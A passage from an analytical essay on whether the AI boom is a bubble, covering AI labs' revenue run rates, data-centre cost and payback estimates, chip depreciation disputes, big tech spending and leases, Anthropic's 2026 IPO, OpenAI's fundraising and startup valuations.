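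OpenAI's history fits this defence. Its annualised revenue was $2 billion in 2023 and then rose to $6 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Its actual revenue was about $4 billion in 2024, and Friar expected about $13 billion for 2025 (Yahoo Finance, *OpenAI CFO*, 2025). If the annualised figures describe the end of 2023 and of 2024, each was about half of what the company earned, or expected to earn, the following year, so it would have been wrong to dismiss either as hype.

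These results are good, but they come from one exceptionally successful company and depended on continued growth. In 2026 OpenAI projected revenue of about $35 billion for the full year, EconoTimes reports, while its run rate in the autumn was near $50 billion. The run rate was higher because sales were much lower in the first half. Sales were flat in the autumn, and $50 billion could be too high or too low for 2027 depending on whether that was a pause, which can't be determined from the run rate. A startup that has just begun selling has no such sales record to check.

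A few disclosures would make the figures far more reliable:

1. The company should give the recognised revenue for the same period. OpenAI's $10 billion quarter was enough to show that $50 billion was plausible as a net run rate and $70 billion was not.
2. It should state the period it scaled up and keep to it. A full quarter would have reduced Cyber Monday to one day in about ninety.
3. It should state whether sales through partners are gross or net, and what share the partners keep.
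4. It should list pilots, usage fees, advertising and contracts that have not begun separately from subscriptions.
5. It should show how much the customers who joined in a given month were still spending six and twelve months later, along with the gross margin on those sales.

The fifth would do the most to answer Avoyan, but it is also the hardest for a young startup to provide, because its customers have not been with it for twelve months. The startup can still report how many of its first trials have ended and how many of those customers stayed. Companies have some reason to keep such details private, since a rival could use them to find unhappy customers. That is a weaker reason for withholding them from investors, who can sign a confidentiality agreement.

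Companies that list on the stock market have to disclose some of this. Maddox noticed that Anthropic seemed to have stopped quoting "ARR" once its shares were trading, and OpenAI plans to list in 2027. Most small startups will never list. Their large investors can demand the figures before investing, but a job candidate offered stock options usually has only the announced run rate.

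## Whether the data centres can earn back their cost

AI companies could keep all their customers and still earn too little to pay for the data centres. CNBC's story from Lisbon quoted an investor on each side of this question. Philippe Botteri, a partner at the venture capital firm Accel, expected the revenue to come from training more powerful models, from new AI services and from an "agentic revolution in the enterprise". Ben Harburg of Novo Capital saw "over exuberance around data centers" and thought a bubble was more likely there than in AI products. In Newsio's copy of the story, he guessed that even Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, would "privately admit" to needing fewer chips than he first planned.

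Training is the weakest item on Botteri's list. A company that rents chips to train a model pays the data centre's owner before the model earns anything, using investors' money or revenue from older models. Training can fill data centres only while someone expects the new models to sell, so Botteri's case depends on services and agents. He told the Lisbon audience that agents were still unreliable because a model's errors build up over ten actions in a row. Teare reports in *Accel’s Report Outlines The Race For Compute Amid Surging Values*, a Crunchbase News article, that Botteri expected better results in 12 to 24 months.

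### Accel's $4 trillion

Botteri was in Lisbon to present a forecast by Accel (2025), which estimated that the world would need 117 gigawatts of new AI data-centre capacity by 2030, enough electricity for Britain, Italy and Spain together. Building it would cost about $4 trillion from 2026 to 2030. SaaStr, a website for software founders, gives the full report's figure as $4.1 trillion, or $35 billion a gigawatt.

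Other estimates of the cost are similar. The property firm JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* forecasts about 100 gigawatts of new data centres of all kinds over the same years, at a cost of up to $3 trillion, or $30 billion a gigawatt. Slides from Columbia Business School put the cost of a 200-megawatt data centre at $8.2 billion, or $41 billion a gigawatt.

Accel also estimated that paying back the investment would take about $3.1 trillion of revenue over the same five years. Revenue of $3.1 trillion obviously can't repay $4.1 trillion. The likeliest explanation is that Accel counted only the part of the cost that falls due by 2030. mc, in *AI as the 21st century utility?*, a post on a personal blog, notes that the report's revenue slide depreciates computers and infrastructure over five years. Equipment bought in 2026 would then put its whole cost into the sum, while equipment bought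 in 2030 would put in only a fifth. If companies spend the same $820 billion every year, the charges up to the end of 2030 come to

820 × (5/5 + 4/5 + 3/5 + 2/5 + 1/5) = 820 × 3 = $2,460 billion.

That leaves about $640 billion of the $3.1 trillion for electricity, staff, interest and profit. Earning $3.1 trillion would keep the owners on schedule, but they would still have $1.64 trillion of the construction cost, or two fifths, to earn back after 2030.

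This reconstruction passes a rough check. mc recalculated Accel's requirement with a three-year life and found that it rose by $673 billion. In the formula above, a three-year life changes the bracket from 3 to 4 and adds $820 billion. The difference is about the size expected if mc shortened the life of the computers but not that of the buildings.

Bain & Company's *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI’s scaling trend* estimates that $2 trillion of revenue a year will be needed by 2030. It assumes that cloud companies can keep investing about a quarter of their revenue, so $500 billion of construction a year requires $2 trillion of annual sales. By that rule, Accel's $820 billion a year would require $3.3 trillion of annual sales. Although Bain's headline figure is lower than Accel's, its rule is much stricter because it leaves room for a company's other expenses and for continued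 building.

Neither figure is a forecast of what customers will pay. SiliconANGLE's *AI factories face a long payback period but trillions in upside* (2025), published two days before the Lisbon interviews, forecast nearly $4 trillion of spending by 2030 and just under $2 trillion of AI revenue, at least $1.1 trillion less than Accel's requirement. On that forecast, the builders would need a decade or more to break even.

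Accel defended its $3.1 trillion figure by saying it was "only" equivalent to raising global growth by 1% to 2% a year for five years. World output is roughly $115 trillion a year. One extra percentage point of growth a year would add about $1.15 trillion in the first year, $2.3 trillion in the second and $17 trillion over all five. To reach $3.1 trillion, AI companies would have to collect 18% of that gain, or 9% if growth rose by two points. It is reasonable to assume that customers would keep the rest.

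The growth Accel assumes is doubtful. The world economy usually grows by about 3% a year, and AI would have to raise that rate by a third or more. Botteri said that anyone who doesn't expect such an effect must wonder "why we're doing all this". That is a fair description of the bet, but it isn't evidence that the bet will pay off. Accel also has a financial interest in the outcome, as an investor in Anthropic and in Nebius, which rents out computing for AI.

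### Burry's charge

Accel's calculation and Michael Burry's accusation against the hyperscalers both depend on how long the equipment lasts. Burry wrote on social media on 10 November 2025 that Nvidia released new chips every two or three years, so companies should not spread the cost of the old ones over longer and longer periods. He estimated that the practice would add $176 billion to the industry's profits through 2028. bclarkcodes (2025), a blog post on the Lisbon interviews, repeats the figure.

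Suppose a company buys chips for $60 billion. It deducts $10 billion a year from its profits if it spreads the cost over six years, or $20 billion a year if it spreads it over three. If its profit before the deduction is $30 billion, it reports $20 billion in the first year under the six-year schedule and $10 billion under the three-year one, though it has paid the same amount for the chips. From the fourth year, the three-year schedule gives the higher profit because the full cost has already been deducted.

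A hyperscaler buys chips every year, which makes the effect larger at first. The table assumes purchases of $60 billion a year.

| Year | Deduction with a six-year life | Deduction with a three-year life | Profit added by the longer life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| 2 | $20 billion | $40 billion | $20 billion |
| 3 | $30 billion | $60 billion | $30 billion |
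| 4 | $40 billion | $60 billion | $20 billion |
| 5 | $50 billion | $60 billion | $10 billion |
| 6 | $60 billion | $60 billion | $0 |

With steady purchases, the extra profit is gone by the sixth year. It lasts longer if the company buys more chips every year, as the hyperscalers have been doing. Profits therefore look best while spending is growing fast. When spending stops growing, the deductions keep rising for several years, possibly just as sales disappoint. If the chips are worthless after three years, the company has to deduct the remaining half of their cost at once.

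Nvidia answered Burry later that month, arguing in a memo to analysts that its customers depreciated their chips over four to six years because the chips lasted that long. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that customers were still fully using the A100, launched in 2020. Michael Intrator, who runs CoreWeave, told CNBC that customers had booked all of its A100s. He said CoreWeave had quickly rented out a batch of H100s, the next generation, at 95% of the original price when their previous contract ended. Burry replied that a chip can be in use without being profitable.

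Both companies had a financial interest in this argument. Nvidia sells the chips, and CoreWeave borrows heavily to buy them and depreciates them over six years. Intrator was also describing only one batch. The hyperscalers' accounts are better evidence, but they conflict. In January 2025 Amazon cut the estimated life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the speed of AI development. Meta raised the estimated life of many of its servers to five and a half years that same month, which it expected to reduce its 2025 depreciation by $2.9 billion.

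Amazon and Meta buy similar machines, so the right useful life is evidently a matter of judgement. Burry called the practice a common kind of fraud, which is too strong, because the companies publish the useful lives they assume and any analyst can redo the calculation with a shorter one. His complaint that these lives are optimistic is more serious. KPMG (2025), the accounting and consulting firm, wrote that AI chips typically amortise in 18 to 24 months, far faster than any hyperscaler assumes.

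### How long a chip earns money

A chip can run for many years, but its owner needs to know how long it will earn a worthwhile rent. An H100, with its share of the server and cooling, uses about 1.4 kilowatts, which costs 11 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. An owner who can rent it out for even 50 cents an hour will keep it running, so full use of old chips is weak evidence that they have earned back their price.

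Suppose an H100 costs $40,000, including its share of the server and network, rents for $2.50 an hour and is busy 80% of the time. It would bring in about $17,500 in its first year. Whether it earns back the rest of its cost depends mainly on how fast the rent falls.

| Yearly fall in rent | Earned after three years, less electricity | Earned after six years, less electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | $42,000 | $67,000 |
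| One third | $34,000 | $42,000 |
| One half | $28,000 | $29,000 |

If rents fall by 15% a year, the owner recovers the $40,000 within three years and makes a good profit afterwards. If rents halve every year, the owner never recovers the cost, and the chip brings in only about $1,000 in its last three years. Burry could therefore be right that six years is too long for the accounts, even if chips last that long, as Nvidia says.

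Some cloud companies charged as much as $8 an hour for an H100 in 2023, during the first rush for AI chips. By late 2025 customers could often rent one for $2 to $3. That is a fall of more than 40% a year, although from an unusually high price. Intrator's 95% figure can be consistent with this fall, because big customers on long contracts had never paid the highest hourly prices. The shortage probably slowed the fall in 2026, since Anthropic was complaining that year about the cost of short-term computing.

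The useful life of a chip therefore depends partly on demand. Customers will take a five-year-old chip in a shortage because they can't get a new one, but they won't in a glut, so every owner's old chips become obsolete at the same time. A limited power supply can also shorten a chip's useful life, because an owner who can't get more electricity may do better to replace working chips with new ones that do more computing with the same power.

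These lives have a large effect on what the whole build-out must earn. Columbia attributes about a third of a data centre's cost to the building and its power supply. At Accel's $35 billion a gigawatt, that leaves $23.3 billion for equipment. An owner who wants to recover a cost *C* over *n* years, with a return of *r* a year, needs a yearly payment of

C × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ).

The figures below are the revenue the owner needs to earn an 8% return if the building lasts 20 years and electricity costs $80 per megawatt-hour. They leave out staff, repairs and tax.

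| Life of the equipment | Revenue needed per gigawatt each year | Revenue needed each year for 117 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | $10.9 billion | $1.28 trillion |
| Five years | $7.7 billion | $0.90 trillion |
| Six years | $6.9 billion | $0.81 trillion |

Electricity accounts for only $0.7 billion per gigawatt. The owner pays almost all of the cost before the first customer arrives.

Anthropic and OpenAI together had revenue of $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to $108 billion a year, and they don't spend all of it on computing. Data-centre owners would need roughly eight times that revenue, though the comparison leaves out other businesses that rent chips and the gains Google and Meta get from using AI to improve their own search results and advertising. Anthropic's sales grew twelvefold in a year, so reaching that level by 2030 is conceivable, but OpenAI's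 sales were flat in the autumn, which shows that such growth can stop.

S&P Global (2026) forecasts that AI infrastructure revenue will rise from $337 billion in 2025 to $1.2 trillion in 2030. Those figures count what suppliers sell to model builders, cloud companies and other buyers. They are mostly money spent on the data centres, so they do not show that the data centres will earn back their cost.

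### Spending in 2026

Companies raised their spending plans during 2026. In February, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta planned to spend more than $630 billion between them, according to Fortune (2026). By the end of July, big technology companies were expected to spend $745 billion, Morales (2026) reported in *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*. Fortune's October figures were about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta, for a total of as much as $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025.

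Some of this spending pays for things like Amazon's warehouses, and the total leaves out Oracle, CoreWeave and every Chinese company. Even so, four companies nearly reached Accel's yearly average of $820 billion in 2026, the first of its five years. They would spend $3.7 trillion by 2030 if they held spending at its 2026 level, or $4.5 trillion if they raised it by 10% a year. Accel's $4 trillion therefore looks somewhat low, and so does the revenue it said would be needed. At Accel's ratio of revenue to spending, $4.5 trillion of spending would need $3.4 trillion of revenue by 2030.

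The build-out is also large by historical standards. Columbia's slides put AI investment from 2025 to 2032 at 2.8% of American output, compared with 2.4% for the railways after the Civil War and 0.8% for the telecoms boom.

Capital expenditure does not include the contracts companies have signed for later years. In October 2026, Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion of these at Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. The Chinese technology site IT之家 breaks this down into $1.3 trillion of future lease payments and $1.9 trillion of other purchases. Alphabet's share was over $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. Meta's was over $800 billion, almost half of it for leases, some lasting 30 years, on data centres it had yet to occupy.

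The $3 trillion is only a rough measure of AI spending. It includes some of Meta's consumer gadgets and the films and other content that Amazon and Alphabet license, but leaves out existing leases and debts. Microsoft's purchase figures also date from June. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley estimate for seven companies, including Nvidia, of also about $3 trillion, plus $770 billion of debt and leases already on their balance sheets.

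A company's balance sheet, which lists what it owns and owes, includes a lease only once the company can start using the building, so leases on unfinished data centres are left off. Fortune (2026) reported that the credit rating agency Moody's counted $662 billion of such leases at the five companies at the end of 2025. Murugaboopathy's Reuters article *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026) put the total at $1.09 trillion by August, nearly four times the roughly $285 billion of leases that the companies had already recorded as debts. Bloomberg's figure of $1.3 trillion suggests that the total roughly doubled in ten months.

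Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments are mostly promises to pay companies such as Google and Amazon for computing, and those companies will use the money to pay for their data centres. The commitments could therefore supply part of the $3.1 trillion that Accel asked about, and should not be added to the figures above. They cover at most 29% of it, and less if some payments fall after 2030. But Anthropic must first earn or raise the money. If it keeps spending 55% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure, it will need sales of about $1.6 trillion to meet the commitments without help from investors.

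### Did anyone need fewer chips?

So far, the evidence goes against Harburg's prediction. The four largest builders raised their 2026 spending plans by about $110 billion between February and October. Worldwide server sales rose 52% from a year earlier to a record $166.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported in Telecompaper's *Global server spend up 52% to record USD 166 bln in Q2*. IDC attributed the growth to both higher prices and larger shipments.

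Data centres are also nearly full. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reported that data centre capacity in the property firm's main markets reached 10.9 gigawatts in the first half of 2026, while the vacancy rate fell to 1.4%. That leaves about 150 megawatts empty, less than the capacity of one data centre in Columbia's example. In late November, Cawley (2026), in *AI data centers are taking over new capacity*, found that AI companies were still taking new space as soon as builders finished it. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, has said that the company's cloud business, AWS, had "largely" sold out its capacity for 2027 and "a good chunk" for 2028. This excludes EC2, AWS's main service for renting servers, according to DCD's *AWS capacity "largely" sold out in 2027, Amazon CEO claims*.

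Low vacancy partly reflects the difficulty of building data centres, rather than demand alone. Accel's report forecast that the United States would be 36 gigawatts short of power between 2025 and 2028, according to SaaStr, and Vincent also cites local planning approvals as an obstacle. Tenants can also lease buildings long before they have the chips or customers to fill them, as telecoms companies did with fibre.

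Harburg may have been partly right about Altman. In November 2025 Altman spoke of commitments worth $1.4 trillion over about eight years. The following February, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030. The second figure is much smaller, but it covers a different period, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI cut its plans. If OpenAI did cut them, other buyers more than made up the difference.

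One year is too short to settle the argument in Botteri's favour. Harburg was talking about how much computing the world will eventually need, and most of the 117 gigawatts doesn't exist yet. The evidence so far shows that the industry had not overbuilt by the end of 2026. A glut would come from the buildings that companies are now signing leases for, which will open in 2028 or later.

### Who loses if the revenue falls short

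Shareholders would usually be the first to lose money. SaaStr concluded from Accel's report that the hyperscalers "don't need to raise debt", because Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Apple should generate $5.5 trillion of operating cash flow by 2030, more than the data centres' $4.1 trillion cost. Operating cash flow is the cash a business brings in before it pays for buildings and equipment. Botteri was more careful and told the audience that the money would come from cash flow and the debt markets.

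His version has held up better. The $5.5 trillion includes Apple, which builds few AI data centres, and the companies have other uses for their cash, such as dividends. Meta's free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, fell by 91% in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI*. By October, both Meta's and Alphabet's free cash flow had turned negative, even though both companies were very profitable.

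The analyst Gil Luria summed up the shareholders' complaint to Fortune as "you're investing all our money". Jassy answers that AWS also took years of investment before demand caught up, and it now brings in over $40 billion a quarter. AWS is a good precedent for patience but a weaker one for spending on this scale, since its first data centres cost a small fraction as much and Amazon could easily have survived their failure.

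Renting moves some of the risk to landlords. According to Columbia's slides, hyperscalers used to build their own data centres and now rent more of them, partly because they are running short of cash and partly because they aren't sure how much computing they will need. A tenant with a short lease can leave, and the landlord then has a very specialised building and a loan to repay.

Suppose a landlord builds a data centre for $10 billion, using $2 billion of its own money and an $8 billion loan, and rents it out for $1 billion a year. If demand then disappoints and similar buildings rent for $600 million a year, the data centre would be worth $6 billion, assuming its value falls in proportion to the rent.

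| Arrangement | Who loses first | Who loses next |
|---|---|---|
| A profitable company has a 20-year lease | The tenant's shareholders, because it pays $400 million a year too much | The landlord and its lender, but only if the tenant fails |
| A profitable company has a five-year lease and leaves | The landlord, which loses its $2 billion | The lender, which loses up to $2 billion |
| An AI startup has a 20-year lease and goes bankrupt | The startup's investors | The landlord, then the lender |

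A long lease therefore protects a landlord only to the extent that the tenant can pay. Meta's 30-year leases leave most of the risk with Meta's shareholders, who could still be paying for a building long after its first five or six generations of chips have been scrapped. Reuters made the same point about the whole $1.09 trillion, saying that if demand fell short, the companies would be left with costly space that is "difficult to shed."

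Lenders face the most risk from tenants and borrowers whose income depends on a few AI companies. Oracle was the first big technology company whose AI data centres turned its free cash flow negative, and it doesn't expect positive free cash flow again until 2028. According to IT之家, it plans to reduce its upfront project costs through supplier credit and customer prepayments. This protects Oracle's cash but shifts some of the risk to suppliers, who may not be paid, and to customers, who pay for computing capacity before it exists.

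Loans against chips are riskier than loans against buildings. If rents fell by a third a year, a lender who seized a three-year-old H100 could rent it out for less than a third of the original rate. In a glut, other lenders would also be selling seized chips. The lender is safe only if the borrower repays faster than the chips lose value, so lenders who set the length of a loan by an optimistic depreciation period can lose money too.

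## Whether valuations were too high, and whether executives can tell

Investors decide what a data centre's owner is worth before the centre has earned back its cost. In the autumn of 2026, about a year after Kutylowski and Avoyan complained about prices, investors sold AI shares heavily. In the same weeks, Anthropic went public in the largest stock-market listing in history. Both events help in judging the prices of November 2025, but they are much less useful for judging the small startups Avoyan had in mind.

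### Share prices since the interviews

On the Tuesday of the interviews, the Nasdaq Composite fell 0.3% to 23,468.32, according to Briefing.com's daily *Stock Market Update* (2025). The Dow Jones Industrial Average, which includes fewer technology companies, set a record that day. Argaam's *Dow Jones gains 560 points, hits record close* attributed the Nasdaq's fall to concern about inflated valuations, so investors were already acting on the worry that the two executives voiced.

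| Date | Nasdaq Composite at the close | Change since the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November 2025 | 23,468 | – |
| 6 October 2026 | 27,600 | +17.6% |
| 16 October 2026 | 26,140 | +11.4% |
| 5 November 2026 | 24,315 | +3.6% |
| 4 December 2026 | 24,187 | +3.1% |

The October high was a record, as The Straits Times' *S&P 500, Nasdaq reach record closing highs as focus pivots to earnings* (2026) reported. Anyone who had sold a Nasdaq fund on the day of the interviews had by then missed a gain of almost 18%. By 4 December, when the Nasdaq closed at 24,187 according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026), the missed gain was only 3%, about what short-term American government debt would have paid over the year. Because the result changed so much in two months, the index alone is not a good basis for judging the warning.

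Chip stocks fell further. The PHLX Semiconductor index, which tracks US-listed chip companies, lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026).

Whether a price is too high depends on what the company will earn, so earnings since November 2025 are better evidence than prices. Before third-quarter 2026 results came out, analysts expected S&P 500 technology companies to report earnings 66.5% higher than a year earlier. If a company's earnings rise by that much while its share price rises by 3%, the price of each dollar of earnings falls by 38%. The comparison is rough because the S&P's technology companies and the Nasdaq are different groups, but it suggests that people who bought large technology companies in November 2025 got at least a year of the growth they had paid for.

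Burry would object that the earnings are inflated too, and the accounting partly supports this. Suppose Nvidia sells a cloud company $40,000 of chips at a gross margin of 75%. Nvidia records $30,000 of gross profit immediately, while the cloud company spreads the cost over six years and deducts less than $7,000 in the first. Their combined profits rise by more than $23,000 before anyone has paid to use the chips. The effect reverses over the next five years unless the cloud company keeps buying more. Some of the growth in technology earnings therefore comes from the spending boom and would end with it.

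### Why investors sold

The week that ended on 16 October 2026 was the Nasdaq's worst since late June. The Straits Times' *Nasdaq climbs as US chip and AI-linked stocks bounce back* (2026) said the main worry was that higher interest rates could curb investment in AI infrastructure. The Federal Reserve had recently raised rates, and the war in Iran had pushed up oil prices, which made further rate rises more likely. On 5 November the Nasdaq fell 5.5%. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data-centre construction.

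Interest rates can lower share prices even when nobody expects a company to earn any less. Investors compare a future profit with what they could get by putting their money elsewhere. If they want a return of *r* a year, a profit of *F* that arrives in *n* years is worth

F / (1 + r)ⁿ

to them today. At 8%, a profit of $100 in ten years is worth $46. At 9% it is worth $42, about 9% less. For a profit twenty years away, the same rise in the required return cuts the value by 17%. AI companies expect most of their profits far in the future, so a rise of a single percentage point could account for much of the Nasdaq's 12% fall from its record.

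Interest rates are a weaker explanation for the fall in chip companies' shares, since many of these companies already make large profits. Their shares fell about twice as far as the Nasdaq, which suggests that investors had doubts about AI spending in particular. But the effects of rates and doubts about AI are hard to separate, because builders increasingly borrow to pay for data centres. Higher rates would therefore reduce orders for chips as well as the value investors put on distant profits.

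The selling on 4 December was more selective. CoreWeave fell 12% and Nvidia 8% after the report that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing, while Anthropic's shares hardly moved. Forlini notes that Nvidia's shares were also hurt by a Senate hearing the day before, at which its former chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified. When a bubble bursts, investors usually sell good and bad companies together because they can no longer count on finding another buyer. That Friday, they mostly sold companies that had received bad news or depended on a customer that had.

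### Anthropic goes public

Anthropic's initial public offering was the first large test of what stock-market investors would pay for a company that builds leading AI models. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reported that the company had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. On 18 November it sold 980 million at $83. The sale raised $81.3 billion, beating SpaceX's June record of $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The offering price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. The shares closed 17% higher on their first day, at $97.17 according to Inquisitr. By 4 December they were trading 45% above the offering price, which implies a valuation of about $2.2 trillion.

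A year earlier, private investors had valued Anthropic at just over $350 billion. Excluding the money it raised in the offering, the company was now worth about $1.42 trillion, four times as much. People who invested in 2025 made somewhat less than four times their money because the company had issued more shares since then.

Sales grew even faster than the valuation. The table compares Anthropic and OpenAI, multiplying their third-quarter revenue by four to get a yearly rate. For OpenAI in 2025, it instead uses the $13 billion that Friar expected for the full year.

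| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation in November 2025 | $350 billion | $500 billion |
| Multiple of revenue in 2025 | 63 | 38 |
| The 2025 valuation as a multiple of revenue in 2026 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Valuation in November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | $1.25 trillion |
| Multiple of revenue in 2026 | 22 | 31 |

On the evidence so far, investors who accepted a multiple of 63 for Anthropic paid too little, although in November 2025 that multiple looked like a good example of what the critics were complaining about. They paid five times the revenue Anthropic would have a year later, a lower multiple than that of many slow-growing software companies.

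Anthropic must keep growing to justify the new price. If investors eventually value it at 25 times its yearly profit, a common multiple for a large and successful company, it must earn $60 billion a year to be worth $1.5 trillion. With a profit margin of 25%, that would take revenue of $240 billion, three and a half times the third quarter's rate. To justify December's share price, it would need about $350 billion, five times the third quarter's rate. Buyers at those prices would then only break even, and the profit needed to give them an adequate return rises with each year they wait.

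Listing made Anthropic's valuation more reliable in one respect. Investors in a startup's preferred shares normally swap them for common shares when it lists, so the overstatement that Gornall and Strebulaev measured largely disappears. But the 980 million shares Anthropic sold were only about 5% of the company, a smaller stake than DeepL sold in 2024. Existing shareholders usually agree not to sell for some months after a listing. With few shares in circulation, it is also hard to borrow them to bet on a fall, so for now a small group of keen buyers still sets the price of the whole company.

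Will Hobbs, the chief investment officer at the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, told Krudy that the opening valuation was "too rich for our tastes". He cited unknowns such as the size of the market and the "moats" that would keep competitors out. The investor Ken Fisher advised people to think twice, because shares often become cheaper well after a listing. Facebook, for example, listed at $38 in May 2012 and lost more than half its value within four months, though people who bought at $38 and held on still did extremely well.

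### OpenAI looks for money

OpenAI was looking for investors in the same weeks and found it much harder. In September it wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, according to The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026), citing the Financial Times. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* that OpenAI had cut the target to about $20 billion by the end of October because some investors had reduced their commitments during the sell-off. The valuation fell to $1.25 trillion.

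OpenAI had secured about $11 billion by early December and had given investors more time to commit. A financial adviser told the Financial Times that not one wealthy client had shown interest and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*).

Investors had reason to hesitate, because OpenAI was asking for a valuation of 31 times its revenue, while Anthropic had just sold shares at 22 times. Anthropic reports gross revenue and OpenAI reports net, but converting Anthropic's figure to net raises its multiple only to about 24. At that multiple, OpenAI would have been valued at about $960 billion. Anthropic was also growing faster and roughly breaking even before unusual charges, and its new shareholders could sell on any trading day.

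That would still have been nearly twice its valuation at the time of the Lisbon interviews. OpenAI was also not about to run out of money. Forlini reports that it expected to spend $45 billion of cash in 2026, but a source said it had $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for almost three years at that rate. Investors were refusing a particular price, as they should if they care about earnings. In a bubble, they would more likely have paid it, expecting to sell at a higher price when OpenAI listed in 2027.

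### The small startups

This does little to test what Avoyan said. He was complaining about smaller startups with hardly any sales, while Anthropic had quarterly revenue of $1.4 billion at the time. Its success doesn't show that those startups deserved their valuations.

Failures among small startups also take years to appear. A company that raises $60 million and spends $2 million a month can survive for two and a half years without selling anything. Funding for European startups fell from a record $121 billion in 2021, during the previous boom, to $52 billion in 2023, Groszkowska and Palchynska report. But closures were still rising in 2024, when Carta, which keeps shareholder records for American startups, counted 966 among its customers, up from 769 in 2023. If the delay is similar this time, most of the startups that raised too much in 2025 will not close until 2027 or 2028, and most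 of the companies that close in 2026 will have raised their money before Avoyan spoke.

New investment can further delay a fall in valuations. At a Web Summit panel in Vancouver in May 2026, the moderator, Susan Li, said that venture capitalists had invested $300 billion in the first quarter, 70% to 80% of it in AI, according to Web Summit's AI-generated summary, *The state of (AI)nvesting* (2026). That would be at least $210 billion in three months, compared with the $160 billion that Fontaine gave for American AI startups in most of 2025. The two totals probably cover different countries, and a few very large rounds probably account for much of the increase. Even so, investors were not abandoning AI. One panellist, Taha Mubashir of Inovia Capital, granted that valuations were stretched but thought the technology had immense potential.

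Down rounds, in which a startup sells shares at a lower price than before, would be an earlier sign of trouble than closures. But a founder can often avoid one by offering investors better terms, as SpaceX did in 2008, when its published valuation rose while its estimated value fell. Distressed sales are also easy to miss. Suppose a startup raised $100 million at a valuation of $1 billion, and a larger company buys it for $100 million to get its engineers. The investors get all their money back through their liquidation preference, the employees' shares are worthless, and the founder can announce a successful sale. The valuation was ten times too high, but a count of closures and down rounds would not include the startup.

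A fair test would be to take the startups that sold shares in 2025 at valuations of more than, say, 100 times their revenue, and look up their sales in 2028. Some will have grown enough to justify their valuations. Avoyan will have been right if the group as a whole earns too little to justify what investors paid, even if one or two of the startups become very large.

Aleksandra Pedraszewska of the venture capital firm vastpoint disagreed with Avoyan. She told Groszkowska and Palchynska that there was "bubble-like activity" among the companies building the large models, but not among those building products on top of them. Adam Kocik and Zuzana Ondrejova of J&T Ventures were closer to Avoyan's view, and expected a shakeout among startups whose products were easy to copy or hard to sell. Pedraszewska backs young European companies that build products, so she was defending her own part of the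 market, much as Avoyan was. The model companies' sales have since weakened her claim about them, while Avoyan's claim remains unresolved.

### What the executives could know

Kutylowski and Avoyan both stood to gain if investors became more careful. Kutylowski's DeepL competes with general-purpose chatbots that also translate, and Avoyan's Picsart competes with many AI image tools. A rival with hundreds of millions of dollars from investors can give its product away and outbid them for engineers. But both men own companies whose value depends on investors' enthusiasm for AI, and DeepL was reportedly considering a listing, so neither would benefit from a general crash. Their warnings were probably sincere, and each naturally thought that other people's companies were the overvalued ones.

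The executives who saw no bubble had a more obvious interest in the boom. Risher of Lyft was the most certain that there was a bubble, and he was also the closest to disinterested, since his company earns its money from taxi rides. But running a ride-hailing company gives him no special knowledge of AI startups' accounts.

Knowing what an executive can observe is more useful than knowing which side the executive took. Executives see their customers' orders and complaints, what rivals offer new staff, and what terms investors propose. Kutylowski is therefore a useful source on how slowly businesses adopt AI, and Smith on whether Microsoft has spare capacity. Neither can see whether another company's customers will renew or how long its investors plan to hold their shares, and both facts are needed to call something a bubble.

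Asking a dozen executives doesn't make up for this. If Edwards had chosen them at random and seven accepted the word "bubble", the true share among all executives there could be anywhere from about 28% to 85%. He did not choose them at random, and they had all been reading the same headlines that week, so their opinions were not independent.

DeepL's job cuts are weak evidence too. They are consistent with the fear that general models will replace specialised products, which would make DeepL's possible $5 billion valuation exaggerated. But companies also cut jobs because AI lets them do the same work with fewer people.

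The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) checked more systematically who forecasts AI well. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd scored 18 months of predictions and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little. The public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) did badly. AI experts came closer but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

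In one of the forecasts, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, they had reached $100 billion by July. Their actual revenue in the third quarter was equivalent to $108 billion a year, also above the forecast.

Todd's results suggest that executives know something about the technology and its sales that outsiders miss. The results do not show whether executives can judge valuations, because Todd did not score predictions of share prices. A forecaster could predict Anthropic's revenue exactly and still lose money on its shares if other buyers had expected even more revenue. Todd could not have scored Kutylowski's remark either, because Kutylowski gave no date, price or company.

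### Right, but years early

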